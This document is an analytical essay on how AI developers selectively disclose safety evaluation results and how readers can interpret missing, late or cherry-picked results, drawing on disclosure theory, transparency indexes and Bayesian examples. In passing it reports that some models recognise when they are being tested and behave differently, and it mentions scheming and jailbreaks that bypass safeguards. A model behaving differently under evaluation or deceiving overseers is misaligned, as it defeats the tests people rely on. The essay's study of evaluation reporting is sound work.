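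What readers can infer from a result missing from an AI developer's report depends on the test. If a company's own policy commits it to a particular test before every release, readers know that a result exists and can treat its absence as bad news. Few developers have run uplift studies, so a reader who finds none in a company's model card has little reason to suspect that the company is hiding one. A developer that wanted readers to trust that it was not withholding results could announce its tests in advance and then report on every one.

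In this example, chance determines which developers have a result, but real developers choose which tests to run. On the assumptions above, with *p* at 0.75, a developer without a result is rated 1/3. If it could test privately at no cost and withhold a bad result, its expected rating would be 5/9, so it would always test. A real developer might still choose not to test, because its own policy could require it to add safeguards or delay a release after a bad result.

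### When nobody knows how many tests were run

Not knowing how much evidence someone has causes the same trouble as not knowing whether they have any. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money for a while before it accepts outside investors. The manager later shows investors the fund's record, but they don't know when the trading began, so he can drop a bad first few months. However long a record he shows, he could have left out an earlier stretch.

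An AI developer may test several versions of a model on dozens of benchmarks, with different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. Readers see only the results the company reports, and seldom know how many combinations it tried.

Some developers report unflattering results, as OpenAI did about GPT-6.2 and jailbreaks. A bad result in a system card is informative, because the developer could have left it out, but it doesn't prove that the card is complete. In Jiang's theory, a manager who is trying only to impress investors will sometimes include early losses that he could have cut. Jiang also describes a 2011 model by Dziuda in which some senders always tell the whole truth, and a calculating sender includes some bad news to pass for one of them.

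### Customers and regulators want different news

The sellers in these models all want the audience to think as highly of the product as possible. A developer's wishes are more complicated, because the same test score can be good news for one audience and bad news for another. If an AI model is excellent at finding flaws in software, that attracts customers who want to fix their code, investors who want growth and researchers who want to work on the best system. It also attracts regulators, and may trigger costly safeguards under the company's own policy.

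A company that is raising money may want to look powerful, while one that faces a hostile bill may want to look harmless. Outsiders often can't tell which concern matters more to a company, so they may not know which result it would least like to reveal. If the public knew exactly how each company weighed the two motives, it could identify that result, and the motives wouldn't prevent unravelling.

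Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of five levels of hacking ability: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In each pair, one developer wants to look capable and the other wants to look harmless. The public doesn't know which is which, and rates every silent developer at 50. The developers that want to look capable publish scores of 70 and 90 and hide scores of 10 and 30. Those that want to look harmless do the reverse. The two at 50 gain nothing either way, so suppose they publish. The hidden scores are then 10, 30, 70 and 90, which average 50, as the public assumed. No developer has a reason to change its choice, so unravelling never starts.

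The public's estimate of 50 is right on average but wrong for every silent developer, whose model is either much weaker or much stronger. Assuming the worst doesn't help, because the worst case is 10 for an investor and 90 for a regulator. This outcome is especially bad for a regulator worried about catastrophe, because the developers of the most dangerous models and the weakest models both stay silent.

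How much a missing result reveals should depend on what the test measures. Nearly every developer wants its model to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection, because customers and regulators value this, so a missing result on one of these tests is more likely to be a poor one. Missing results on tests of hacking or biology are harder to interpret.

Mixed motives also explain why critics accuse the industry of both hiding dangers and advertising them. A developer can please both audiences by announcing a powerful model together with strong controls on who may use it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview this way. That doesn't show that the company had commercial reasons for withholding the model, because a developer concerned only with safety might have done the same. But because developers have mixed motives, readers should expect to see more results that make a model look both powerful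 and well controlled, and fewer that show it to be weak or poorly guarded.

### An experiment with simulated AI products

The theory assumes that readers draw careful conclusions from incomplete information. Erlei and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can do this. They recruited 330 people online, and each made ten decisions on each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and judging whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer alone or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, and participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

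Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. They put three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems without telling participants how many, and replaced the systems after every round so that nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, which was an accuracy score for each system. Every good system scored about 90%, as did a third of the lemons. The other lemons scored about 65%, so a low score always meant a lemon, but a high score didn't guarantee a good system. These participants were split into six groups of 50. Another 30 people got full disclosure, which added a rating of the data behind each system. They faced nine lemons and one good system, and full disclosure identified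 the good one with certainty.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Extra coins per task from seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 8 (could be chance) |

Partial disclosure helped people choose better AI systems but didn't change how often they used AI. With three lemons, the extra 36 coins were equivalent to about 1.2 more correct answers out of ten. With nine lemons, the scores were of little use because most high-scoring systems were lemons. The best choice was then to work alone, but many people kept using the systems.

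Participants who saw only names overestimated how common lemons were when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates hardly improved over 30 rounds.

People earned about 91 coins more per task with full disclosure than with no disclosure, or roughly three more correct answers out of ten. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them about 147 coins each over the whole experiment, which Erlei and colleagues put at around 20% of what they could have earned. The researchers suggest this may be due to overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI, but they didn't test these explanations.

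Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure rules can help consumers even when the information is incomplete. Their results support this when low-quality systems make up no more than about half of the market. They don't show that companies would disclose voluntarily, because the simulated sellers made no choices. Every system had to display its score, even a bad one, and the researchers fixed how often a high score was misleading. Readers of a system card can't be sure that bad results are included or that misleading ones are limited to a set rate.

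The experiment also provides little evidence about expert readers, because its participants had little experience of the tasks. A specialist might spot a weak test or a missing result. Expertise may not be enough, though, because most evaluation results are uncertain. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions when an AI's advice was certain, but failed to adjust their views properly when it was uncertain.

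Catastrophic risk is even further from what the experiment measured. Participants made small, frequent mistakes and learned of each one immediately, while a disaster would be rare and might come without warning. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that people might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure if systems were lemons because they were unsafe rather than inaccurate. The participants also bore the consequences of their own mistakes. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who had never used it, so a customer might read an honest report of the danger and still choose the model because it writes the best code.

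## How much developers have published

AI developers have reasons both to disclose and to withhold information, so theory alone can't show how much they publish. Several groups have tried to measure it, and their estimates of the share of models with published safety information range from about three in four to about one in a hundred, depending on what they count.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

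Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton run the best-known measurement, an annual index of what companies disclose about their foundation models (large general-purpose models, including frontier models). The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources used to build it, 30 on the model, its tests and its release, and 36 on its use after release. A company earns one point for each question on which it discloses enough.

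Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then showed each company its draft score and let it correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little, because they may reflect how much effort each put into replying.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The fall looks like a collapse in transparency, but the three editions measured different things:

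- **The questions changed.** Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. They also made some stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in broad terms, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.
- **The companies changed.** Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the index and averaged only 24. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 46, so these three newcomers account for roughly 5 of the 17 points lost.
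- **The way of gathering information changed.** In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, and on average each made new information public on 16.6 questions. In 2025 only 7 of the 13 did so, and the researchers compiled the rest from public sources. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

Some of the decline is probably real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. Harder questions would lower everybody's score, but they don't obviously explain this change in ranking.

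The index's findings on evaluations don't depend on a comparison between years:

| What the company disclosed in 2025 | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
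| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

A model that saw a test's questions during training may remember the answers instead of working them out. This usually inflates its score, so on a hacking or biology test it would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Readers can't correct for this because no company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests.

Wan and colleagues think companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help sell the model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. The index defines risks broadly enough to include bias and unreliability, so the four companies that reported risk tests at release (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) may not have reported on weapons or hacking.

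IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, compared with 46 for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. IBM also disclosed that one small model in its Granite family cost about $10 million. A company whose models are cheap and far from the frontier has fewer secrets to protect and less alarming results to report. The developers whose models most worry biosecurity experts ranked in the middle.

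The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This fits the theory that companies disclose when their audience penalises them for withholding information. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to ask about its training data.

### Which developers test for dangerous capabilities

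The index gives one point for risk results, whatever the risk. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rated how detailed developers' published tests for dangerous capabilities were. It assessed one model from each of seven developers in four areas, including scheming, which means that a model deceives the people overseeing it or works around their controls.

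| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | High | High | High | High |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | High | High | High |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High, from an outside tester |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal, no figures | Minimal, no figures | None | None |
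| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | None | None | None |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | None | None | None | None |

Zhipu's missing results are easier to excuse than xAI's. GLM-4 dates from 2024 and was much weaker than Claude Opus 4, so Zhipu had less reason to test whether it could help with weapons. The institute found that xAI had published no model card for Grok 3 and no safety results in its announcement.

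The institute also counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card, including 36 on dangerous capabilities, and 17 in Google's, including 8 on dangerous capabilities. These counts are rough, since the institute places Anthropic's tests for deception and related behaviour on pages 19 to 48 in one part of its comparison and pages 22 to 51 in another.

Page counts also exclude material published elsewhere. Google had released its scheming tests and some of its cyber tests as open source, along with a 45-page technical paper. An outsider could rerun those tests on the public model, which is arguably more useful than another 20 pages of description.

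Five months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found a substantial gap between the top three developers and a second group made up of xAI, Z.ai (Zhipu's new name), Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The second group's disclosures about risk assessment had major gaps, although some of its members had recently improved. The institute also criticised Anthropic for running no human uplift trials in its latest round of risk assessment. In the institute's July comparison, Anthropic had been the only developer with such a trial.

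### What companies promise to share

A developer's safety framework is its own policy for managing catastrophic risks, and readers should be able to learn from it what results to expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper includes quotations and reasons for each score so that others can check the researchers' judgement.

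Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for promises to share evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%, so at least one company had made a fairly strong promise, which makes it harder for the others to argue that such promises are impractical. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall.

The scores are low partly because the researchers held a young industry to the demanding standards of much older ones. They are also low because many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step, or will take it "as appropriate", so an outsider can't tell whether the company has broken its word. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

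These scores measure what companies have written in their frameworks, not how much they publish or whether they keep their commitments.

### Missed and late reports

Google and OpenAI had both signed the White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models, but in the spring of 2025 both were accused of falling short. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

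Google considered its Gemini 2.5 release a "preview", according to the Future of Life Institute, and said it would publish a detailed technical report once the series was generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own system card.

Google's defence that the model was an unfinished preview is weak, because people could already use it, and calling a model unfinished doesn't reduce its risks. For several weeks, when the information would have been most useful to critics, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all. The first model card, published in mid-April, was about six pages long, and critics complained that it had little detail on safety. The Future of Life Institute assessed a fuller 17-page version that came later.

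OpenAI had a better argument for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. The model was weaker in many respects than o3, for which OpenAI published a full card the same month, and reports on every minor model would overwhelm readers. But OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 wasn't on the frontier, and without a card readers had little evidence to dispute this. OpenAI also published results for nine of its models on a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, which covered matters such as harmful content, jailbreaks and made-up facts, but not help with weapons or hacking.

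A late report does more damage when the model is downloadable. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticises DeepSeek for releasing its open-weight model v3.2 without making clear whether it had tested the model for safety. The article concedes that v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But unlike Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek could not have withdrawn its model if tests had gone badly.

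### Counting every release

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading companies in China had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of the releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

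Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes how SemiAnalysis made its count. SemiAnalysis listed 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched their model cards, release notes and technical reports. It counted only figures or substantive conclusions about something specific, such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the company had trained or tested its model for safety didn't count. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but the document doesn't tie a result to a particular model.

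The researchers also didn't extend a flagship model's results to its other sizes, which lowers the percentage. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes results only for the largest would score 10%, even though the smaller versions are probably less dangerous. The count also includes models from 2021 and 2022 that were too weak to need most of these tests. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their models differently, and noted that they may have run tests without publishing them.

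SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published cards for some of their major releases, and their percentage would probably be higher. But the same rules would also count every minor version without its own results as a miss, including GPT-4.1 at launch.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control. This finding avoids most of the problems above. It concerns only the strongest models and the gravest risks, so many small or old releases can't distort it.

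A much more flattering figure comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. However, they searched the text for keywords, which can appear in a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". A card can also mention biological weapons without reporting any test, so 75.2% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these models with published safety results.

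Chae and colleagues also found that popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Documentation depended mainly on the developer, with Google and Meta using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. People who download models apparently don't favor well-documented ones, or at least not enough to show up in the figures.

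### The record by late 2026

The leading developers published much more with their models in 2026 than they had a year earlier, and xAI changed the most:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed results for Claude Opus 4 in all four areas | System cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | Results for o3 in all four areas, no card for GPT-4.1 | System card for GPT-6.2 on release day, with a chapter on internal use |
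| Google | Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late | A 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon |
| xAI | No card for Grok 3 | Extensive documentation for Grok 4.6 |
| Chinese developers | No dangerous capability results for DeepSeek R1 or GLM-4 | By mid-September, no frontier text model with results across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control |

Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, according to Campsie and colleagues, who compared leading models' cards in September.

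One collection of 22 model and system cards contains roughly 476,000 words. The reported average for a system card is about 30,700 words, or about a third the length of a novel. That average presumably leaves out some shorter model cards, since 22 documents of that length would total about 675,000 words. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average, and OpenAI's longest was for GPT-6 Astra.

This progress concerns released models. The counts of missing reports exclude models that developers have not released, such as Anthropic's three and OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Unreleased models may be a company's most capable ones.

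### Why two reports are hard to compare

A reader who has two developers' reports may still be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. The cards that the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025 show why. All three leading developers tested hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, but each used its own set:

- Anthropic used 58 challenges in five categories, such as cryptography and web attacks, as well as a set of 39 called Cybench and three simulated networks.
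- OpenAI used 100 challenges at three levels of difficulty, from high school to professional, and two simulated attacks on a network.
- Google used 26 challenges from earlier work, three tests of finding vulnerabilities, and 50 new challenges.

If one model solved 60% of Anthropic's challenges and another solved 60% of OpenAI's, a reader couldn't tell which was better at hacking without knowing how hard each set was.

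Developers' results can be hard to compare even when they use the same benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic both used SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, but Anthropic used only a hard subset, so a lower score for its model could have reflected harder questions. In biology, all three developers listed a test of virology questions, probably SecureBio's each time, but each gave it a different name. A specialist might recognise the overlap, but a legislator's assistant probably wouldn't.

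Scores are also hard to compare because testers run models differently. Campsie and colleagues point to the software wrapped around a model and how much reasoning it is allowed to do before it answers. These can change a model's score on the same questions, so a gap between two developers' scores may come from their set-ups.

Developers' verdicts are as hard to compare as their scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it tracked cyber abilities but had no formal threshold for them, while Google had thresholds both for models that help human attackers and for models that attack autonomously. The same hacking result could therefore have triggered Google's policy but not Anthropic's. A reader who saw a warning from only one company might draw the wrong conclusion about which model was stronger.

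Developers often have good reasons to design their own tests. Models come to score near the maximum on older benchmarks, and a new benchmark may measure a danger that the old ones missed. But when a developer replaces a test, readers can't compare its new model with its earlier models or with those of its rivals.

Campsie and colleagues also note that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic has reported this in its own models and says it reduces confidence in the results. If two models got the same score for safe behaviour but one usually recognised the test, their scores would mean different things, even if the developers had used the same questions, tools and settings.

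## Estimating a model's risk from a selective report

Even a reader with only one report has to allow for the developer's choice of what to include. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much to allow for this. The reader compares how likely the same report would be if the model were dangerous with how likely it would be if the model were not.

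### A worked example

Suppose that before opening the report, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could substantially help a novice make a weapon. The developer has a test for this ability that gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the model has the ability and 10% of the time if it doesn't. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 have the ability. The test gives alarming results for 160 of the 200 and for 80 of the other 800. That leaves 760 models with reassuring results, and 40 of those have the ability. A reassuring result therefore lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 5%:

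(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%

An alarming result raises the estimated risk to 160 out of 240, or about 67%. Both figures assume that the developer ran one test and would have published the result either way.

Now suppose that the developer tested three variants of the model, which either all have the ability or all lack it, and published only the most reassuring result. If the model has the ability, all three tests are alarming 51.2% of the time (0.8³), so the developer has a reassuring result to publish the other 48.8% of the time. If the model lacks the ability, the developer has one 99.9% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, about 98 with the ability and 799 without it would come with a reassuring report, so the reader should estimate about an 11% chance that the model has the ability. That is about twice the right estimate if the developer had run only one test.

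The published result would look the same whether the developer had hidden two alarming results or none:

| Alarming results out of three | Models with the ability | Models without it | Estimate for a reader who saw all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 583 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 19 | 194 | 9% |
| 2 | 77 | 22 | 78% |
| 3 | 102 | 1 | 99% |

With ten variants the estimate is 18%, and with more it rises back towards 20%, because a developer that tries often enough will get a reassuring result whether or not the model is safe. The calculation also assumes that the tests err independently. If they tend to err together because of a shared flaw, the estimate for three variants is between 5% and 11%. If the variants really differ in ability and the developer releases the one that tested safe, 5% is still the right estimate for that variant.

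### What silence is worth

Suppose instead that the developer runs one test, always publishes a reassuring result and publishes only half of the alarming ones. Readers know that it ran the test but see no result. Out of 1,000 models, 80 with the ability and 40 without it would have no published result, so a model without one has a 67% chance of having the ability, the same as a model with a published alarming result. If the developer hid only one alarming result in ten, fewer models would lack a published result, but the chance for each would still be 67%.

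A reassuring result from this developer still justifies the face-value risk estimate of 5%, because the developer would have published it in any case. When there is only one test, a developer's practice of hiding bad results gives readers reason to suspect one when it publishes nothing, but it doesn't make a good result less reliable.

In practice silence usually has several possible explanations, and the estimate is sensitive to them:

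| What the reader believes about the developer | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| It ran the test, and withholds only alarming results | 67% |
| It ran the test, and withholds half of the alarming results and a tenth of the reassuring ones | 43% |
| There is an even chance that it never ran the test, and it withholds half of any alarming results | 25% |
| It ran the test, and withholds half of all results, whatever they are | 20% |

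Developers' incentives to withhold therefore matter less to a reader than the evidence about whether a test took place.

### Choosing the test

A developer that runs several tests and publishes the most reassuring one does the same thing as the developer with three variants. In its account of the biological and chemical risk from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely for dangerous abilities. But it published results only for six multiple-choice tests, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Open-ended work is closer to what an attacker would do, so the unpublished results were probably more informative, though they may also have been more dangerous to publish.

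Companies select in the other direction when they advertise. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the rest. On one benchmark, OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o after prompting it to reason step by step, but compared it with models that had not been prompted this way. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

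The choice of statistical method can matter as much as the choice of test. In its early study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, OpenAI split the task into five stages and treated each as a separate experiment. Because running more experiments raises the chance of a false positive, OpenAI set a stricter threshold for statistical significance, and no result met it. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that adding them together gives a statistically significant benefit for experts.

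His argument is reasonable, but a critic who picks the statistic after seeing the data has the same freedom he objects to. Researchers can avoid the dispute by registering their main measure before they start, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial.

### Reporting the best of several runs

The best-documented case of picking among runs comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many private variants there and publish the score of only their preferred variant. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March, and the researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

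Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. The highest of several scores is likely to reflect good luck, and on average it overstates the model's quality. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

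The size of the effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but one passage of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while another gives about 50 points from 20. They couldn't measure Meta's actual gain because they couldn't see the private scores. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimates the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this fades to zero as new votes come in. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark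 the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

LMArena is probably right that the bias on its leaderboard is smaller than the simulation suggests. The overlapping margins don't help its case, though, because the bias arises from choosing the luckier of two noisy scores. Its best argument, that new votes reduce the effect of luck, doesn't apply to system cards. A developer typically runs a dangerous capability test once before release, and nobody adds data afterwards. The developer may also want a low score on such a test, so choosing the luckier result would make the model look safer.

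### Weak elicitation

A developer can publish every result it has and still mislead readers if its testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the model's abilities. In the worked example, suppose that weak elicitation cuts the test's chance of catching a model with the ability from 80% to 40%. A reassuring result then lowers the estimated chance that the model has the ability only from 20% to 14%.

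In 2024 Meta published a test of whether models could find and exploit flaws in software, and concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, thought the test was unrealistically hard because models had to answer at once, with no room to reason. When they let models reason, use ordinary programming tools and make several attempts, the top score on one set of tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

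Repeated attempts explain little of that rise. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on a single attempt with the tools, and only 0.20 on twenty attempts with the original set-up. Glazunov and Brand still thought that models had far to go before they mattered to professionals, so Meta may have been right that the danger was low, but its scores were not evidence of that. Weak elicitation need not be self-serving, since Meta was testing a rival's model.

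AI Lab Watch collects cases from developers' tests of their own models, including two in which the same model scored much higher when it was tested or scored differently. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an earlier Claude model on part of RE-Bench, which measures AI research skills, although METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable. In its only test of AI research, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for a model that had one attempt at each task. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

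Both of DeepMind's scores can be accurate, but the second is usually the one relevant to danger, because an attacker can keep trying and use the attempt that works.

A company can also test one version and sell a stronger one. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, with a system card that covered only Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) argues that Pro was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. A correction says Pro is probably the same model run several times, with the best answer selected. That weakens the complaint, since tests of the underlying model may cover much of what people can build on top of it. But OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because the extra computing could raise its scores, and readers couldn't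 tell whether it had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Results only with safeguards on

If a developer tests a model only with its safeguards on, a low score may reflect refusals. In the extreme case, a model with the ability is no more likely to give an alarming result than a model without it. The reader's estimate of the probability that the model has the ability should then stay at 20%, whatever the developer reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists testing only with safeguards on as a form of selective disclosure, because the model may prove more dangerous once someone finds a jailbreak.

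Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. Google was also letting customers retrain some versions without restricting the training data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic tested only "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and didn't say how often they still refused. OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. For Llama 3.1, Meta published one sentence saying that it had found no meaningful help to malicious users, and didn't say whether it had tested the model with safeguards.

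*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a shorter account of the same research, includes a demonstration with four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone planning a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

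| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the knowledge scores couldn't tell GPT-4o from o1, and one who saw only the compliance rates couldn't tell o1 from Gemini. The difference between o1 and Gemini matters if the safeguards fail, because o1 has the higher knowledge score. The researchers chose their cut-offs for danger, 60% and 20%, only as illustrations.

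### Tests that disappear between models

When a developer's report omits a test that the developer ran on its previous model, readers can't be sure whether it stopped running the test or ran it and didn't publish the result. In the worked example, the risk estimate is 25% if the two explanations are equally likely. An unexplained omission is therefore a reason to ask questions, but only weak evidence of danger.

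Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) show in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that developers' reporting can become less detailed over time. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models, and scored the detail on seven subjects, such as bias and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to interpret the results). Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined similarly. Across all companies, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the mix of companies had changed.

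The researchers also interviewed ten people at AI developers. One said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that companies avoid the subject of the environment because they don't want to look bad. These interviews are rare direct evidence that companies leave subjects out because of how the results might look. But they concern social harms, and ten people are too few to represent the industry. The average score for bias also rose again in the last quarter studied.

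Developers sometimes keep reporting a test but drop their earlier warning about it. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had saturated the company's version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the test's threshold, without repeating the warning. A reader who had only the Claude 4 report would have given the result too much weight.

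Some developers explain why they replaced a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says the company adopted harder tests of disallowed content because the old ones were saturated. It also warns that scores for older models come from their latest versions, so they may differ from those published at launch. A developer could reassure sceptics by running the old and new tests once on the same model, so readers could connect the two series of scores.

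### Timing

When a developer's report is late, readers have to interpret its absence. On April 2, 2025, eight days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google of breaking a 2024 commitment to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks.

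While the report was missing, Google had told readers that results existed. A reader who assumed that Google withheld only bad results would have put the chance of a dangerous ability at 67%. When results appeared, Google DeepMind judged that the model lacked dangerous biological and chemical abilities. Outsiders can dispute that judgement, but the delay evidently didn't mean that the company had found something alarming.

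OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late. Neither case shows that a developer delayed because its results were bad. If companies are often late for ordinary reasons, a few weeks' delay is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

### Why it is easier to prove an ability than to rule it out

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, at least under the test's conditions. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have elicited it well. A score is therefore normally a lower bound on what the model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without details of elicitation is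 "just a claim about a testing configuration".

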